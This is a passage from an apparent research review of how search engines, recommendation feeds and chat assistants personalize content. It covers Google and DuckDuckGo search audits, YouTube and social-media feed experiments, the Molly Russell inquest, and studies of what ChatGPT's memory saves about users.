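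Searches for parties varied more. Two people looking up Angela Merkel's party, the CDU, shared only 5.4 of about nine links on average. Many of the other links led to the party's local branches, which differ from city to city. Once the researchers removed links that named a town, the average number of unshared links fell from 3.6 to 1.8 for the CDU and from 3.1 to 1.0 for the Greens. For the CSU, which stands only in Bavaria, the number hardly fell, and the researchers noted that the CSU result pages contained many news items that overlapped less.

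Krafft and colleagues call these remaining links the "scope for personalization". It is an upper limit on personalization, because they had no duplicate accounts and some of the differences must have been noise. The volunteers chose to take part, and many heard about the project through the news magazine Spiegel Online, so they were not typical Germans. If most of them had similar views, their pages might have looked alike even if Google did personalize by politics.

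A few volunteers had pages that shared almost nothing with the others, and the researchers traced most of these to language settings. For example, someone in France who searched for the AfD, a German far-right party, also got results for the Agence française de développement, the French development agency. Pages that differ for this reason can look like the isolated bubbles that Pariser described, but the difference doesn't push anyone towards a political opinion.

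The strongest evidence that Google personalizes political searches comes from *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* (Matter, Hodler and Ladwig, 2022). The study used 150 sock puppets, simulated users with a chosen history, in 25 American cities from October 2020 to February 2021. A third behaved like Democrats, a third like Republicans and a third like people with no party. Each partisan user visited three to five partisan websites a day and ran several partisan searches, always clicking the top result. None was logged in to an account. Every day, all 150 also ran the same election-related searches, such as "illegal ballots".

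The average Jaccard index between two users was 0.58, which means they shared about six websites out of eight. This figure is not comparable with the smaller difference that Hannák and colleagues found, because the simulated users were spread across the country and no two were duplicates. The 0.58 therefore combines the effects of user data, location and noise.

The changes in results as a simulated user's history grew are better evidence of the effect of user data. The more often the simulated user had visited its favourite sites, the more of them Google put on the first page. Hannák and colleagues had found no such effect eight years earlier. Google may have changed since then, or several months of browsing may affect results more than 30 days of clicking.

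Yet results pages were not more conservative for Republican browsing histories or more liberal for Democratic ones. The frequently visited sites that gained were mostly popular and fairly centrist. Fringe sites so rarely reach the first page that even frequent visits to them made no visible difference.

The city's politics influenced search results more than the user's own politics did. In Democratic cities, everyone got somewhat more liberal results than in Republican cities, mainly because Google favoured local news sites. A conservative in a liberal city would therefore see more liberal sources than a conservative elsewhere, which is the opposite of a bubble built around personal beliefs. Matter and colleagues compare this to buying newspapers before the internet, when people read the local paper and a few titles they already knew. They add that it could still be bad for democracy if people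 rarely see sources that contradict the prevailing local views.

### DuckDuckGo against Google

The most widely reported study of the subject came from DuckDuckGo, a competitor of Google that promises not to track its users. DuckDuckGo stands to gain if people believe that Google traps them in a bubble, and Google has its own interest in having its results seen as neutral. However, DuckDuckGo published its data and code, so others can check its argument.

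In DuckDuckGo's *Measuring the "Filter Bubble"* (2018), 87 American volunteers searched Google for "gun control", "immigration" and "vaccinations" at 9 p.m. Eastern time on a Sunday, first logged out in private browsing mode and then normally. In private mode, 52 of the 76 desktop users got a results page for "gun control" that nobody else got, and 70 did for "vaccinations". The company concluded that most people see results unique to them and that private mode offers almost no protection.

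But a page counts as unique even if the only difference is that two links are swapped or a box beside the main results shows a different video. The ordinary links for "gun control" came from only 19 different websites across all the participants, so it is unlikely that they saw dozens of completely different sets of sources.

DuckDuckGo's best evidence is a comparison of edit distances, the number of changes needed to turn one page of results into another. For "gun control", one person's private and normal pages were 1.03 changes apart on average, while the private pages of two random people were 2.89 apart. The company inferred that Google recognises people in private mode from their internet address or browser characteristics. But a person's two searches also come from the same place and quite possibly reach the same data centre, which could also explain why their results are more alike.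 DuckDuckGo replaced local links with a placeholder, but that would not remove other differences between regions or data centres. If each volunteer had run every private search twice at the same moment, the company would have known how much of the variation was noise.

The similarity between results pages from private and normal browsing can also support the opposite conclusion. If cookies and logins strongly influenced results, removing them should have changed the pages more than it did.

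Southern reports in *Google Refutes DuckDuckGo's Claims of Creating a "Filter Bubble"* that Google said the study wrongly treated every difference as personalization and had not controlled effectively for time and location. The first criticism is correct, but the second is a little unfair, since DuckDuckGo had everyone search at the same time and checked for local links by hand. Danny Sullivan, Google's spokesperson on search, called it a "myth" that people get significantly different results and said that Google never personalizes them by demographic profile. His claim about demographics fits what Hannák and colleagues found for age and gender.

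Google and DuckDuckGo also mean different things by "personalization." Search Engine Land's *DuckDuckGo study says Google search personalization perpetuating 'filter bubble'* notes that Google does not count adapting results to a user's location as personalization, although many people in the search industry do. Google can therefore truthfully say that it personalizes very little, even when two people in different cities see different results.

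### What people type and what they click on

In nearly all these audits, the researchers chose the queries and no real users chose what to read. In a study published in Nature in 2023, Ronald Robertson and several co-authors let participants make both choices themselves. During the American elections of 2018 and 2020, participants installed a browser extension that recorded the links Google displayed, the ones they followed and the other sites they visited, according to Scimex's *Are Google Search algorithms creating an online 'echo chamber'*. The researchers scored how partisan each news source was based on who tended to share it, Nature Asia reports, and compared the scores with each participant's own politics.

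The data covered 275 people in 2018 and 418 in 2020. Northeastern University, where several of the authors work, reports that people's politics had a "small and inconsistent relationship" with how much partisan and unreliable news Google showed them. Their politics were more consistently related to which results they followed. Strong partisans on both sides read considerably more partisan and unreliable news than their search results contained. Tech Policy Press quotes the researchers as saying that Google contributed little to unreliable news reading compared with other routes, such as going directly to a favourite site.

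This study is better evidence against a political filter bubble in search than any of the audits with fixed queries. The participants wrote their own searches, so their results reflected both their wording and any data Google had about them. Even with both influences, Democrats and Republicans did not reliably see different news. However, the study scored whole sources, so it could miss differences in political leaning between articles from the same newspaper. It also covers only news, so it cannot show whether people with different health worries or money troubles get different advice.

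Trielli and Diakopoulos examined the effect of wording on its own. They found that Americans with different politics use different queries but get very similar results, which the researchers call a "mainstreaming effect". *Algorithmic Misjudgement in Google Search Results* (2024) cites the finding as evidence against filter bubbles in search.

That seems to conflict with Leung and Urminsky's nuclear energy experiment, in which the assigned search phrase strongly affected opinions. The likely explanation is that a phrase such as "nuclear energy is bad" already contains a conclusion, so the search engine finds pages that match it. The searches people wrote for themselves were much less slanted. Slanted wording can therefore narrow search results severely, but most people don't seem to phrase political searches that way.

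Search results can also vary with the language of the query. *Google, How Should I Vote?* (2024) cites research in which search engines portrayed historical atrocities and migration differently when people entered the same query in different languages. A bilingual person could therefore get two different accounts of a war even if the search engine had no data about them. The words a person types can have a much larger effect on the results than any effect the audits have traced to stored data.

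### Gaps in the evidence, and AI Overviews

The audits count links, which is only a rough guide to what people learn. Two different links may lead to the same news agency story, so swapping them makes no difference. But a link that disappears may be the only one with a warning about a dangerous drug. Hannák and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the contents of the pages, and they did not judge whether personalization made the results better or worse. If links differ only slightly between users, widespread harm from personalized search is unlikely, but a few people could still be seriously harmed.

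The choice of queries is another limitation. Researchers mostly used popular searches, political topics and names, and looked only at the first page of results. They have much less evidence about private subjects such as debt, addiction or a failing marriage, where a long search history might reveal most about a person. Averages can also hide unusual users, as the German volunteers with foreign language settings show.

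The evidence is also old. Hannák and colleagues collected their data less than two years after the filter bubble debate began, and even the simulated-voter searches ended in February 2021. In 2024 Google introduced AI Overviews, which puts summaries written by a language model at the top of many results pages. These summaries are in effect chat answers, and an audit of links cannot measure how much they vary between users.

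Researchers have begun to audit these summaries, but not to measure how they differ between users. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 popular searches over 40 days in March and April 2026, each in a fresh browser without cookies or history so that earlier browsing could not affect the results. An AI Overview appeared for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions but only 9.5% of the others. Someone who types "is ibuprofen safe with alcohol" may therefore get an answer written by AI, while someone who types "ibuprofen alcohol" gets a list of links, even if Google knows nothing about either of them.

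In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) examined 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care. They tested whether the summaries tell people what they seem to want to hear, for example by confirming that a food is safe when the question suggests that it is. They found no evidence of this. But they kept the location, browser and settings the same, so they did not test whether two mothers with different histories would get different advice.

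*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) uses a month of browsing records from 900 American adults. They clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview in only about 1% of visits to pages that had an overview. The study did not measure whether the summaries differed from one user to another. Still, if people rarely open the sources, they are unlikely to notice what a personalized summary has left out.

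No audit from 2025 or 2026 appears to have sent the same query from different logged-in accounts and compared the AI Overviews they received. Such an audit would need the same duplicates and simultaneous searches as before, but it would be harder to carry out because a language model can word its answer differently each time, which adds noise, and because comparing two paragraphs takes more than counting shared links. The need for one is growing now that Google's AI Mode can use personal data. For now, the finding that search results differ little between users applies only to the links below the AI Overview.

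## How much recommendation feeds shape what individuals see

Recommendation feeds are much more personalized than search results because they have no query to narrow the choice. Someone who types "airport" into a search engine has ruled out almost everything on the web before the search engine uses any information about them. When someone opens YouTube or X, the feed has to use the person's history to pick a few items out of millions.

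In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) created 100,000 sock puppets, had each one watch 100 videos of a single political leaning, and then checked the first video YouTube recommended on its homepage. That video was very right-wing for 65.5% of the sock puppets that had watched very right-wing videos, but for only 24.1% of those that had watched centrist ones. In the search experiments by Hannák and colleagues, personalization changed Google's first result in about 5% of cases. The studies measured different things, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

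### The feedback loop

A feed works in a cycle. The system predicts how likely a person is to watch, like or share each available item, shows the items with the highest scores, records how the person reacts, and uses those reactions to update its predictions.

Recommending videos based on past clicks can turn a slight preference into a lopsided feed. Suppose a woman clicks on 12% of the crime videos she sees and 10% of the gardening videos. Her feed starts with equal numbers of both, and after each round the system divides the next feed in proportion to her clicks. The ratio of crime to gardening videos grows by a factor of 0.12/0.10, or 1.2, every round. Even though her tastes don't change, crime makes up 55% of her feed after one round, 71% after five and 86% after ten.

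Real feeds are usually less extreme than this. YouTube mixes in popular videos and the latest news, and people get tired of seeing the same thing. But the loop could be stronger if watching changed the woman's tastes, for example by making her more afraid of crime and so more likely to click. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a political version of the loop as a major hypothesis about how feeds polarize people. In this hypothesis, users engage with posts that match their views, and the algorithm counts this as success and shows them more of the same. The loop is weaker in search because each new query interrupts it.

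Recommendation feeds also influence what people post. According to *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*, people want attention and so repeat whatever behaviour the algorithm rewards, and companies usually choose what to reward with profit in mind. Facebook's early algorithm, for example, favoured clicks, likes, comments and time spent on the site.

### Three ways to audit YouTube

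The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in 2018 that YouTube "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". She and others feared that its recommendations led people down a "rabbit hole" of more and more extreme videos. In 2019 YouTube changed its algorithm to recommend less material that comes close to breaking its rules. The three audits described here came after that change, so they can't show whether the fear was justified in 2018.

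Haroon and colleagues tested for rabbit holes by having each sock puppet play a video and then follow the "up next" recommendation up to 20 times, as autoplay would. The videos hardly became more extreme. On a scale from −1 (most left-wing) to +1 (most right-wing), the average moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for the very left-wing sock puppets and from +0.77 to +0.79 for the very right-wing ones. YouTube also recommended videos with other views. Even for very left-wing sock puppets, 16% of the first homepage recommendations leaned right. The evidence in *Consensus or conflict*, a review of research on recommender systems, also fits a narrowing of what people see better than complete isolation from other views.

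The audit's most worrying result is that 36.1% of the sock puppets came across at least one channel that earlier researchers had listed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic, even though such channels never made up more than 2.5% of recommendations. Small chances add up over many recommendations. If each of 20 recommendations has a 2% chance of coming from such a channel, the chance of meeting at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. However, the lists were broad and included channels labelled "Socialist" and "ReligiousConservative", so coming across a listed channel was not necessarily harmful.

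Real people ignore most recommendations, unlike sock puppets, which follow every one. So Chen, Nyhan and colleagues studied 1,181 Americans in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022). Participants let a browser extension record the YouTube videos they watched and the recommendations beside them in the second half of 2020. Only 6% watched anything from an extremist channel, and 0.6% accounted for 80% of the time spent on such channels. That is equivalent to about seven people, too few to show much about what such viewers are like. Of the views of extremist videos, 84.7% came from people who already subscribed to at least one extremist channel, and about half came through links from outside YouTube.

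Chen and colleagues also defined "rabbit hole" strictly. A person had to follow a recommendation to an extremist channel, or to an "alternative" one that promotes discredited views as unfairly marginalized. The channel had to be more extreme than what the person was already watching, and the person could not already subscribe to it or to any similar channel. This happened to 3% of participants and in 0.01% of video visits. Chen and colleagues call these figures a lower bound, and they can't rule out that YouTube had recommended extremist channels years earlier to some of the people who now subscribe to them.

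A panel like this records what people watched, but not what they would have watched without recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, designed an experiment to fill that gap. They took the viewing histories of 125 real people, most of whom watched far-right videos, and gave each history to four bots. All four watched the person's first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about each of them. For the next 60, one bot kept copying the person. The others chose only from YouTube's recommendations, taking either the top video in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar or a random one from the homepage. Hosseinmardi and colleagues then calculated

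preference = experience − algorithm

where "experience" is how partisan the copied person's videos were and "algorithm" is how partisan the recommended ones were. The result was positive for all three rules, which means that people watched more partisan videos than the recommendations alone would have given them. The gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content.

In a second experiment, bots with a far-right viewing history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 moderate videos, whether the bot had watched 30 or 120 videos before the switch. They lasted longer on the homepage, especially after a longer viewing history.

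One of these studies found that recommendations closely fit a user's politics, and another found that they have a moderating effect. The findings differ mainly because the studies compare the recommendations with different things. In a hypothetical case, a man left to himself would pick eight far-right videos out of ten. Five of every ten videos YouTube recommends to him are far-right, compared with one in ten for a typical viewer. An audit that compares him with the typical viewer will correctly find that his history has made his recommendations much more extreme, while one that compares the recommendations with his own choices will correctly find that they moderate what he watches.

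The comparison by Haroon and colleagues is more useful for measuring personalization because their sock puppets differ only in viewing history. Hosseinmardi and colleagues answer another important question, whether someone would be better off ignoring the recommendations. However, their measure of preference is not entirely independent of YouTube, because earlier recommendations may have helped form the tastes that the bots copied.

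### Experiments on real feeds

Audits record what feeds contain. Researchers who want to measure how feeds affect people have to change the feeds of randomly chosen users and compare those users with everyone else. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran this kind of experiment with outside academics during the 2020 American election.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment most relevant to filter bubbles. The typical American user got 50.4% of their Facebook content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and 14.7% from those on the other side. For some of the 23,377 participants, the researchers moved like-minded sources down the feed for three months, which cut those sources' share of the feed from 53.7% to 36.2%. This had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including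 hostility to the other party and belief in false claims. The results rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, a shift that would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with feeds that showed the newest posts first. People spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, while Facebook users saw less uncivil content. Iyer (2023) notes in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that the change did not significantly reduce polarization.

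Meta could not block publication of the results, but the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, said that the company had influenced the research agenda. Meta also made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ordinary feed during the chronological-feed experiment, so the comparison group did not get the usual algorithm. Three months is also short compared with the years that many participants had already spent on Facebook. Nyhan and colleagues add that increasing like-minded content might do more harm than reducing it does good, but they considered testing this unethical.

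Two experiments that researchers ran on X without the company's help found that changing users' feeds affected their political attitudes. In the summer of 2024, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange American users' feeds for a week. An AI model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. One group saw about 91% less of this material than its control group, and another saw about 23% more. On a 0-to-100 thermometer of feelings towards the other party, the first group ended 2.11 degrees warmer than its control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06) and the second ended 2.48 degrees colder than its own (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 4.79).

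Stanford University (2025) compares a change of two degrees with three years of change in American attitudes. This comparison makes the effect look large partly because national attitudes move slowly. Both intervals come close to zero. The final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so it can't show whether the effect lasted. The changes in anger and sadness that participants reported while scrolling were no longer detectable in that survey.

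In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 users to X's own algorithmic feed or its chronological feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among people who had used the chronological feed before, those who switched to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans care about, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Across all the questions on policy and current events, their views moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Hostility between the parties did not change.

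Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were used to it. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm had already introduced these users to new accounts. Newcomers to the algorithmic feed were more likely to follow conservative activists, and people who follow such accounts keep seeing their posts after switching to a chronological feed. This could explain why Meta's experiment with chronological feeds found no change in attitudes. Another possible explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

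Neither experiment on X tested whether personalization changes people's politics. Piccardi and colleagues varied the amount of hostile material. In Gauthier's experiment, the algorithm increased the conservative share of political content for everyone, from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents. An algorithm could do this without any data about its users. The Facebook experiment with like-minded sources came closest to changing how well a feed matched each person's politics, and it found no effect on attitudes. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) also found only limited polarization from short exposure to filter-bubble recommendations in experiments modelled on YouTube. The evidence that feeds influence people is therefore stronger than the evidence that personalization causes that influence.

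### The death of Molly Russell

All these experiments measured the political attitudes of American adults, but the best-documented case of serious harm from a feed involved a British schoolgirl and was unrelated to politics.

Molly Russell died in November 2017, aged 14. She had viewed thousands of images that depicted or promoted self-harm and suicide, according to the campaign group Good Law Project. At the 2022 inquest, the senior coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that Molly, who was depressed, had died after harming herself, and he declined to call her death a suicide. He also cited "the negative effects of online content". Another campaign group, Clean Up the Internet, reports that the records of her feeds led Walker to find that material that recommendation algorithms chose had contributed to her death. The social media companies had resisted disclosing those records.

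Walker then sent a report on preventing future deaths to the British government, Meta, Pinterest, Snap and Twitter (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Molly Russell*, 2022). He urged separate platforms for adults and children and a review of the algorithms that the sites use to provide content (ITV News, *Social media firms should separate content for adults and children*, 2022). He also asked the government to consider an independent regulator (Leigh Day, *Molly Russell coroner calls on social media companies to take action*, 2022).

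A depressed teenager who lingers on an image about self-harm gives a feed the same signal as a gardener who lingers on a picture of roses. If the system measures success by attention, it will show each of them more of the same. This feedback loop can harm users in individualized ways without anyone at the company wanting to hurt them.

Walker could not compare Molly's life with one in which she had the same depression but an unpersonalized feed, and Molly might have found some of the material by searching or by following particular accounts. Still, a feed that ignored its users' histories would be unlikely to show anyone thousands of such images, because most people do not want to see them. The inquest is strong evidence that a personalized feed can contribute to a death, but it does not show how often this happens.

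### Lessons for chat assistants

The evidence on feeds partly supports both Bogen's fears and Bruns's argument. Feeds personalize far more than search does, but experiments have found small or undetectable average effects on political attitudes. A feed did, however, contribute to a girl's death. Strong personalization can evidently do serious harm to a few people even when it barely changes most people's opinions.

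An experiment finding that memory hardly changed the average user's opinions would not show that memory is safe, because a study of 1,000 healthy adults could easily include nobody who was suicidal or losing touch with reality. Researchers would have to recruit vulnerable people, with proper safeguards, or look for rare, severe outcomes in the records of a very large number of users.

The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues suggests that switching off an assistant's memory for people who already use it may not reveal the effect memory has had. If an assistant with memory has spent a year encouraging someone's distrust of their family, that distrust won't disappear when the company deletes the assistant's notes. Researchers would find little change and might wrongly conclude that memory had no effect. Giving memory to new users at random would be a better test.

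The YouTube audits also show how much the results depend on what a personalized system is compared with. An assistant that remembers a man's complaints about his boss may take his side more readily than one that doesn't, but still be more balanced than the friend he would otherwise have called. Comparing the two assistants measures the effect of personalization, but the comparison with the friend is closer to what matters for the man.

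It is less clear how far the findings on feeds apply to chat. A question limits what an assistant can reasonably talk about, much as a query limits a search engine, so chat may personalize less than a feed does. But an assistant can also write new text instead of only selecting from existing posts, as a feed does.

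## What chat assistants remember about their users

The best evidence on what chat assistants remember about their users comes from records that ChatGPT users donated to researchers. ChatGPT had saved notes on their goals, jobs and health, usually without being asked, and most of the notes matched what people had written. Search companies have held similarly private information for decades but used little of it to rank results. Google began to change this in 2026, when it let people connect their email and photos to the AI part of its search engine.

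### How a fact gets from one chat into the next

A language model retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so the product around it has to store text about the user and supply it again. ChatGPT's saved memories work like this:

1. A user mentions something while asking for help, such as "I'm vegetarian. What can I cook tonight?"
2. The model passes a short note, such as "User is vegetarian", to a small program called the bio tool.
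3. The bio tool stores the note in the user's account.
4. When the user starts another chat, ChatGPT adds the stored notes to the model's input along with the new question.

In Kirk and her co-authors' formula for a personalized model, the user is therefore, in practice, just more text in the model's input. Deleting a note stops it from influencing later answers unless the same fact reaches the model another way. This can happen in several ways, shown here with invented examples.

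| What the model receives | Who chooses it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Custom instructions | The user | "Keep answers short. I teach chemistry." |
| Saved notes | Usually the model, sometimes the user | "User has a nut allergy." |
| A summary of past chats | A background process | A paragraph about the user's job, family and current projects |
| Passages from old chats | A search that runs when the user asks something | What the user wrote in March about a rash |
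| Data from connected accounts | The user picks the account, and the system picks the items | A hotel booking in Gmail |

A saved note records one fact without its context. A search through old chats can bring back a person's exact words, including something they wrote in anger a year ago and no longer believe. A connected account can contain things the user never told the assistant, including messages from friends and relatives who never agreed to share them with it.

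### What ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude keep

OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's memory twice since 2024. Its saved notes depended on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip, and went out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process called "dreaming", which goes through past chats and picks out useful facts without such cues. In June 2026 it released a more capable version, first to paying subscribers in the United States, and planned to extend it to free users and other countries within weeks.

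The new version also revises old facts. After a trip, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". In OpenAI's example of the earlier problem, a user in California wants a late takeaway and gets a list of restaurants in Singapore. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, the score for keeping facts current rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%, so the new system still fails about a quarter of these tests. The score for following preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%.

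These tests reward ChatGPT for using what it has stored. OpenAI names three aims for memory: carrying facts forward, following preferences and staying up to date. None of these aims includes leaving out irrelevant personal details, unless the user has asked for that with an instruction such as "don't bring up Stan again". A system could therefore score well and still mention a user's divorce when they ask for a recipe.

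ChatGPT used to show saved memories as a list of separate entries. The new summary page shows the highlights of what ChatGPT has about a user. Users can correct or dismiss details and say which topics to bring up, but they have to ask ChatGPT if they want to know more. A summary is quicker to read than a long list, but it may leave out a detail that the user would want to delete. Even after a user deletes a fact from memory, it can remain in an old conversation.

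Google's Gemini began learning from users' past chats in August 2025, and Google switched the setting on by default. Users decide separately whether to connect Gemini to Gmail, Photos, YouTube or Search, and can pick which apps to include. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in January* describes these connections as opt-in.

Anthropic added memory to Claude in September 2025, first for workplace teams. Users can read and edit a summary of what Claude has stored, and each project has its own memory, so notes about one client stay out of the work for another. This is close to the separation that Sampson and Bogen recommend, but it only helps people who sort their conversations into projects. If someone asks about a blood test and a job application in ordinary chats, Claude's memory does not keep the two separate.

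### What ChatGPT had saved about 65 people

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) paid 300 ChatGPT users in the United States and Europe to request their chat histories and donate them. Participants had to have at least 100 conversations and to have been active for at least 90 days. Dash and colleagues searched the histories of 80 of these users for the record that ChatGPT's bio tool leaves each time it saves a note. They found 2,050 notes on 65 of the users, or roughly 32 each.

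Only 84 of the notes, or 4%, followed a message with a word such as "remember" or "save". ChatGPT started the other 96% itself. The word search may have missed some requests, since Dash and colleagues list only English terms and 30 of the 65 people mostly wrote in other languages. But it would have to have missed hundreds to change the overall result.

Dash and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label what the notes contained. It marked 28% as containing personal data under the GDPR, most often names and details of people's economic, social or cultural background. This is probably too low as a legal estimate, because the GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person, and nearly every note in someone's account relates to that person.

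The GDPR also gives extra protection to certain kinds of data, including health, religion and political opinions, and these categories are a better guide to how intimate the notes were. About 7% of notes contained such data, but 54% of people had at least one such note, and 35% had a note about their health.

OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless the user asks. Around 140 notes contained specially protected data, but only 84 notes of any kind followed a detected request. If the labels are roughly right, ChatGPT must have saved at least fifty sensitive notes without being asked.

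This is a privacy failure, but stricter compliance would also have a drawback. If ChatGPT saved health information only on request, it could not warn the man with kidney disease about ibuprofen, because few people would think to ask it to remember their condition. OpenAI's rule therefore conflicts with the best argument for memory as a safeguard.

Dash and colleagues also found "psychological information" in 52% of notes. This is less alarming than it sounds, because they counted any reference to a person's mental states. Desires, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals, appeared in 73% of these notes, and emotions in 14%, or about 7% of all notes. One note about emotions recorded that a user felt lonely despite having friends and family. Another psychological note recorded that someone relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because they had little money and limited access to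 their doctors. ChatGPT also saved far less sensitive details, such as a user having just learned what a Gantt chart is.

These notes still differ from advertisers' profiles. Dash and colleagues point out that an advertising platform can use broad categories, such as people interested in fitness, while an assistant that helps someone over many months needs to know what that person is trying to achieve. The notes accordingly contained far more about lasting goals than about passing moods. Information about a person's goals would be just as useful to anyone trying to sell them something as it is to an assistant trying to help them.

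Most of the notes were faithful to what people had written. The study's headline figure of 84% is the average share of a note's words that also appear somewhere in the person's history, not the share of notes that are true. The history included earlier notes, so a mistake ChatGPT had saved once could count as support for the same mistake later.

GPT-4o's ratings of meaning are more informative. It rated 77% of notes as direct statements or paraphrases of what the user had said, 14% as logical inferences, and 9%, or about three notes per person, as weakly supported or unsupported. The 9% is probably an overestimate, because some notes came from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not access.

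### What the study missed

The study's 80 participants were heavy users who had signed up for paid online research, and 58 were men. ChatGPT would have fewer notes on someone who rarely uses it. The labels for personal data are also rough, since GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators only 74% of the time, compared with 93% for psychological content.

A more important limitation is that participants donated their data between July 2025 and January 2026, before OpenAI released its new memory system. The bio tool also recorded only saved notes, whereas ChatGPT had been able to draw on past chats since April 2025, so Dash and colleagues counted only part of what ChatGPT could use at the time. Repeating the study today would probably require a different method, because a background process may not leave a record in the conversation where it found a fact.

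Dash and colleagues tried to estimate how much more an assistant could save. They showed smaller open models examples of messages and the notes ChatGPT had made from them, then had the models write notes for other messages. Human raters judged around eight in ten of these notes very similar to ChatGPT's. When the models made a note from every message instead of only the ones ChatGPT had selected, the share of notes that were sensitive rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%. The higher share may be inflated, because the researchers had already dropped messages that GPT-4o considered free of personal details. But the number of notes grew several times over, so the amount of sensitive information grew much more than the share of sensitive notes did.

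People also seem to tell ChatGPT more over time. Karnam and colleagues found that their participants began to disclose personal data more often, and more kinds of it, and that most were doing so by mid-2025. Health was the most common topic, at 10.1% of conversations. All 300 participants had kept using ChatGPT, though, so the study may have missed people who found it intrusive and stopped.

### What a model can work out from ordinary conversation

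People reveal facts about themselves without stating them. If a woman complains to an assistant about night shifts and asks how to calculate a drip rate and whether her union can call a strike, she is probably a nurse. A human reader would notice this too, but would need a long time to read thousands of conversations.

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested how well several language models could guess facts such as location, income, age and sex from the comments of 520 Reddit users. GPT-4, the best of them, was right about 85% of the time on its first guess. In one example, a mention of a "hook turn", an unusual way of turning at a junction, was enough to place the writer in Melbourne.

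The researchers scored the models against what human readers had worked out from the same comments, so the 85% applies only to facts that a careful person could find. Still, the models in that experiment are more than three years old, and a year of private chats contains more clues than most people's public comments.

Inference weakens the controls that companies offer. While writing an answer, a model with access to past chats can guess that the user is a nurse, even if no saved note mentions nursing. The memory page would show nothing to delete. To prevent the guess, the user would have to delete the conversations or stop the assistant from using them.

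Inferences can also be wrong. One participant in the Dash study asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved a note that the user likes Nirvana. That guess is harmless and very likely correct, but the same reasoning could turn a father's questions about his daughter's eating disorder into a note that he has an eating disorder himself. Later answers about diet would then wrongly assume that he does.

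### Search logs are intimate too

Search engines collected this kind of information before chat assistants did, including what people type during an illness or a breakup. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of their names. Reporters at The New York Times soon identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. Her searches included "numb fingers" and "60 single men".

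Search engines did much less with this information. In the audit by Hannák and colleagues, results for health questions hardly varied between users, so Google could have held years of someone's searches about numb fingers and still shown them much the same links as everyone else. An assistant with memory can build its answer around that history. The main change from search to chat is therefore how much of the data affects the answer.

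Search logs also seldom show why someone looked something up. Arnold told the reporters that she often looked up medical conditions for her friends, so a profile based on her searches would have wrongly attributed several illnesses to her. In a conversation, people tend to explain themselves, mentioning for example that the numb fingers are their own, that the numbness started after a fall and that they are afraid of losing their job. Karnam and colleagues found an average of six exchanges per conversation, which leaves plenty of room for such details.

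A saved note is much easier to use than a search log. It contains a conclusion in plain language, so an advertiser or thief who obtained it would not have to interpret thousands of queries. But the difference is shrinking, because a language model can now turn an old search log into the same kind of notes.

### Google connects its search engine to people's email

Google has started to use much more of the data it holds about its users. In January 2026 it introduced Personal Intelligence in AI Mode, the conversational part of its search engine. The feature lets AI Mode draw on a user's Gmail and photos. In Google's example, AI Mode suggests an old-fashioned ice cream parlour for a family outing because the user's photos include many selfies with ice cream. Search Engine Land's *Google brings Personal Intelligence to AI Mode in Google Search* adds that the feature draws on a person's search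 and YouTube history. A user's past searches can now influence the wording of an answer as well as the order of the links.

The feature spread quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Who could use it in AI Mode | What they could connect |
|---|---|---|
| January | Paying subscribers in the United States | Gmail and Photos |
| March | Anyone in the United States with a personal account | Gmail, Photos and other Google apps |
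| May | People in nearly 200 countries and territories, in 98 languages, without a subscription | Gmail and Photos, with Calendar to follow |
| November | Rollout of new connections begins | Wallet added to Gmail, Photos and Calendar, with Drive and the Gemini app due within weeks |

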